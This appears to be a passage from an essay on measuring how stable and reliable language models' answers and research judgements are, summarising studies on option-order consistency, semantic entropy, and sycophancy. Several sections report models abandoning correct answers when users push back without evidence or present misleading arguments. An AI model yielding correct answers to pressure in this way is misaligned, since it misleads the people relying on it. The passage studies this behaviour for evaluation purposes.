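A stronger test of stability is to vary the order of the options and count only the answers that stay the same. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* with 1,700 multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level or from law exams. They presented each question eight times, with the options in different orders. They tested six general language models, twelve open reproductions of Jev, and two versions of Jev itself, which gives probabilities for the listed options instead of writing an answer.

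| Models | Accuracy when all eight answers agreed |
|---|---|
| Six general language models | 78.5–82.2% |
| Two versions of Jev | 62.1–63.3% |
| Twelve Jev reproductions | 30.2–66.3% |

Even for the general models, about one unanimous answer in five was wrong. GPT-6.1-sol gave unanimous answers to 80.9% of the questions and was right on 78.5% of those. It had been right on about 71% of all the questions in their original order, so unanimity justified only modestly more confidence. A lack of unanimity was more useful as a warning, since the same figures imply that the model was right on only about 40% of the questions where its answers varied.

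GLM-5.3-Flash gave the same answer in all eight attempts on only 35% of questions, but 82.2% of those answers were correct. Unanimity may be stronger evidence of correctness in a model that often changes its answers, because it repeats fewer of its errors in all eight attempts. But GLM-5.3-Flash's unanimous answers may have come from easier questions, and Song and colleagues caution that the models can't be compared fairly because they differ in coverage and overall accuracy.

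Repeating the questions in a fixed order was a much less demanding test of stability than changing the order. One of the Jev reproductions gave the same answer to every question in all eight identical requests. When the order changed, it gave the same answer every time on only 64% of the questions, and 42% of those stable answers were wrong. Stable answers were more reliable on a general-knowledge benchmark, where about 92% of Jev's were right. A developer therefore can't assume that stable answers are as reliable for research judgements as they are for familiar questions.

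### Why measures of scatter miss consistent errors

Several methods for detecting errors rely on disagreement between samples. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024. It samples several answers to a question and groups those that have the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" don't count as a disagreement. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

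$$-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

For ten answers, semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.67 if six share one meaning and four share another, and 1.61 if the answers split evenly among five meanings. It is 0 if all ten mean the same thing, whether they are right or wrong.

This makes semantic entropy useful for catching answers that a model invents differently each time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as more suspicious 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used just five samples per question, which limits how much disagreement it could find. But its explanation, that models learn the misconceptions from their training data and repeat them with confidence,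 is plausible.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also compares samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) notes that the developers of consistency-based detectors had already acknowledged it. That study also found that four main kinds of error detector, including some that don't compare samples, all did considerably worse on errors that a model repeats.

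Classifiers that read a model's internal activity may do better, scoring between 77% and 92% in *The Confidence Manifold*. But a developer has to train such a classifier on answers already known to be right or wrong, and few research views are known to be either. The classifier may also learn to detect something other than truth. Tran trained one on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then tracked its score through the conversation. The score rose when the model corrected an error, but also when it repeated one, so the classifier seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer. This result had some support in one other model, but didn't hold up on new questions in four more.

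### Whether models can tell good objections from bad ones

Repetition reveals little about consistent errors, so a developer might learn more by arguing with the model. Many experiments have done this, but they often count every change of answer as a failure. *FIGS* (2026) applied one such measure to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence. The measure recorded a change of side in 25, and the paper's own judge considered 14 of those changes correct. In most of the other 11, the model's first answer was already right.

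Testing models only with bad arguments creates a similar problem, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after each had answered correctly. The models abandoned a worrying share of their correct answers, between 17.5% and 97.3%, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Every model did so more often when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, although this made the argument no better.

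*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models had some ability to judge counterarguments. They were less likely to accept one if their original answer was right, and more likely to accept one that was better reasoned. But casual, assertive pushback changed their answer 84.5% of the time, whether the original was right or wrong.

Huang and Zhang's study is more useful here because it covers current models and includes questions where the researchers could tell whether a model was correcting a wrong answer or giving up a right one. They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on moral judgements, and six of them on arithmetic as well. On the arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, when a fairly confident user disagreed. It often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was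 no objection, and in 70% to 91% for most of the polite objections. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly changed its answer without visible working. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would not have shown this difference.

The moral judgements had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang measured only whether the models changed their verdicts. The models that did so when a user stated the opposite opinion weren't generally the ones that did so when a user expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini's rate of change rose by 38 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Claude Opus 5 barely changed in either. That might be good judgement or rigidity, and these results don't distinguish the two because the users' objections contained no reasons.

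The effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's 21 earlier answers had split fairly evenly than on those where all 21 had agreed. Some of this could be reasonable. Suppose a model treats a user's disagreement as independent evidence that is right 60% of the time. If the model was 55% confident in its answer, the disagreement should lower this to 45%, which changes the verdict. If it was 90% confident, it should still be 86% confident. Changes are harder to justify on questions where the model had been unanimous, and for Claude Sonnet 5 a fairly confident opposing opinion still raised the rate of change on these by 17.5 points.

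When a model changes its answer in response to an argument, it may only be copying the conclusion. Tran collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two of the errors and starting a new conversation fixed none, while telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%. But telling it a wrong answer also made it abandon many right ones. In a related test, one retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. So a developer who states the desired conclusion in a "decisive argument" could think a model followed the reasoning when it only repeated the conclusion. Tran mostly tested small open-weight models, and larger ones may copy less.

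### Whether training against yielding makes models rigid

A developer whose model yields too easily might train it to stand firm. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the other effects of such training. They distinguished abandoning a right answer because a user disagrees without evidence from correcting a wrong answer after reading a note with real evidence. They trained four small open-weight models to resist unsupported disagreement, on four sets of questions.

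The training made models yield to pressure less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also made the model worse at using evidence in at least one of two tests, though sometimes only slightly. The clearest case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task. It abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown good evidence. A developer who measured only resistance to pressure would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline in correcting errors.

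The trade-off did not appear on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training made the same model better at both. Training for both goals together also helped, but Ma and colleagues still found a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations. The notes always supported the right answer, so some of what Ma and colleagues count as using evidence could be the copying that Tran found.

Groups of models show a similar pattern. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong peers damaged a model's right answers much more than unanimous right peers repaired its wrong ones, and that asking the model to reason first didn't reliably help. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) used three datasets to test six ways of making models less conformist. Each method that increased resistance to wrong peers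 also made models less receptive to right ones. Models conformed most when they had no independent way to check their answers, and in those cases the trade-off was unavoidable.

This is a serious problem for research judgements, which are often hard to check independently. Telling a model to stand firm will probably make it more dogmatic. Giving it a way to test objections, such as access to the data behind a disputed experiment, could help it reject bad objections and accept good ones.

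### Whether reasons tie down a model's answer

One of Huang and Zhang's experiments comes close to testing Plato's idea directly. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to arithmetic problems with texts they had written themselves, then had a user object. When the text gave only the right value and verdict, objections made the model abandon the answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often. When the text also gave the full correct working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. Having the reasons did seem to help the model keep the right answer.

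But when the researchers introduced an error into one step, the flawed working also protected the wrong answer it led to. Still, under two kinds of challenge, Sonnet 4.6 corrected the flawed working in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the correct working in only 6% and 4%. The protective effect of correct working was too uncertain to confirm on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite effect when the user stated an opposing opinion.

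On the moral questions, a model's own written rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3 points on average, compared with a bare verdict. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument, produced much of the same reduction. So if a model defends a research view better after writing two pages about it, a developer can't assume that the argument in those pages made the view stable.

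### Testing responsiveness without knowing the right answer

A developer can test whether a model's research view responds properly to new information without knowing whether the view is right, because it is often clear which way the information should move it. Suppose a model reads a report on a safety experiment and gives the proposed model a risk score of 45. The developer could then alter the report and ask for a new score. Reordering the sections should not change the score, and neither should adding a reviewer's long complaint about a software version that had no effect on the results. But the score should rise if the altered report includes a discovery that the test questions had leaked into the training data, because the reassuring result is then much weaker evidence of safety.

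The steady model is easier to test this way, because any change in its score comes from the change in the report. The scattered model's scores have a standard deviation of 13, so the developer would need about 20 scores for each version of the report to detect a 12-point rise with reasonable confidence. Each version also needs a fresh conversation, so that the model can't repeat its earlier score.

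Passing this test doesn't show that the score is right. If the leak raises the true score from 58 to 70, the steady model could move from 45 to 57 and still be 13 points too low. Similarly, an able physicist in 1880 would have ignored irrelevant objections and taken good experiments seriously, but would still have believed in the luminiferous aether. The developer also has to decide which changes matter, and could make the same mistakes as the model.

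A developer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model gives the same low risk score after being told that the main experiment was worthless, the score didn't depend on that experiment, whatever reasons the model gave.
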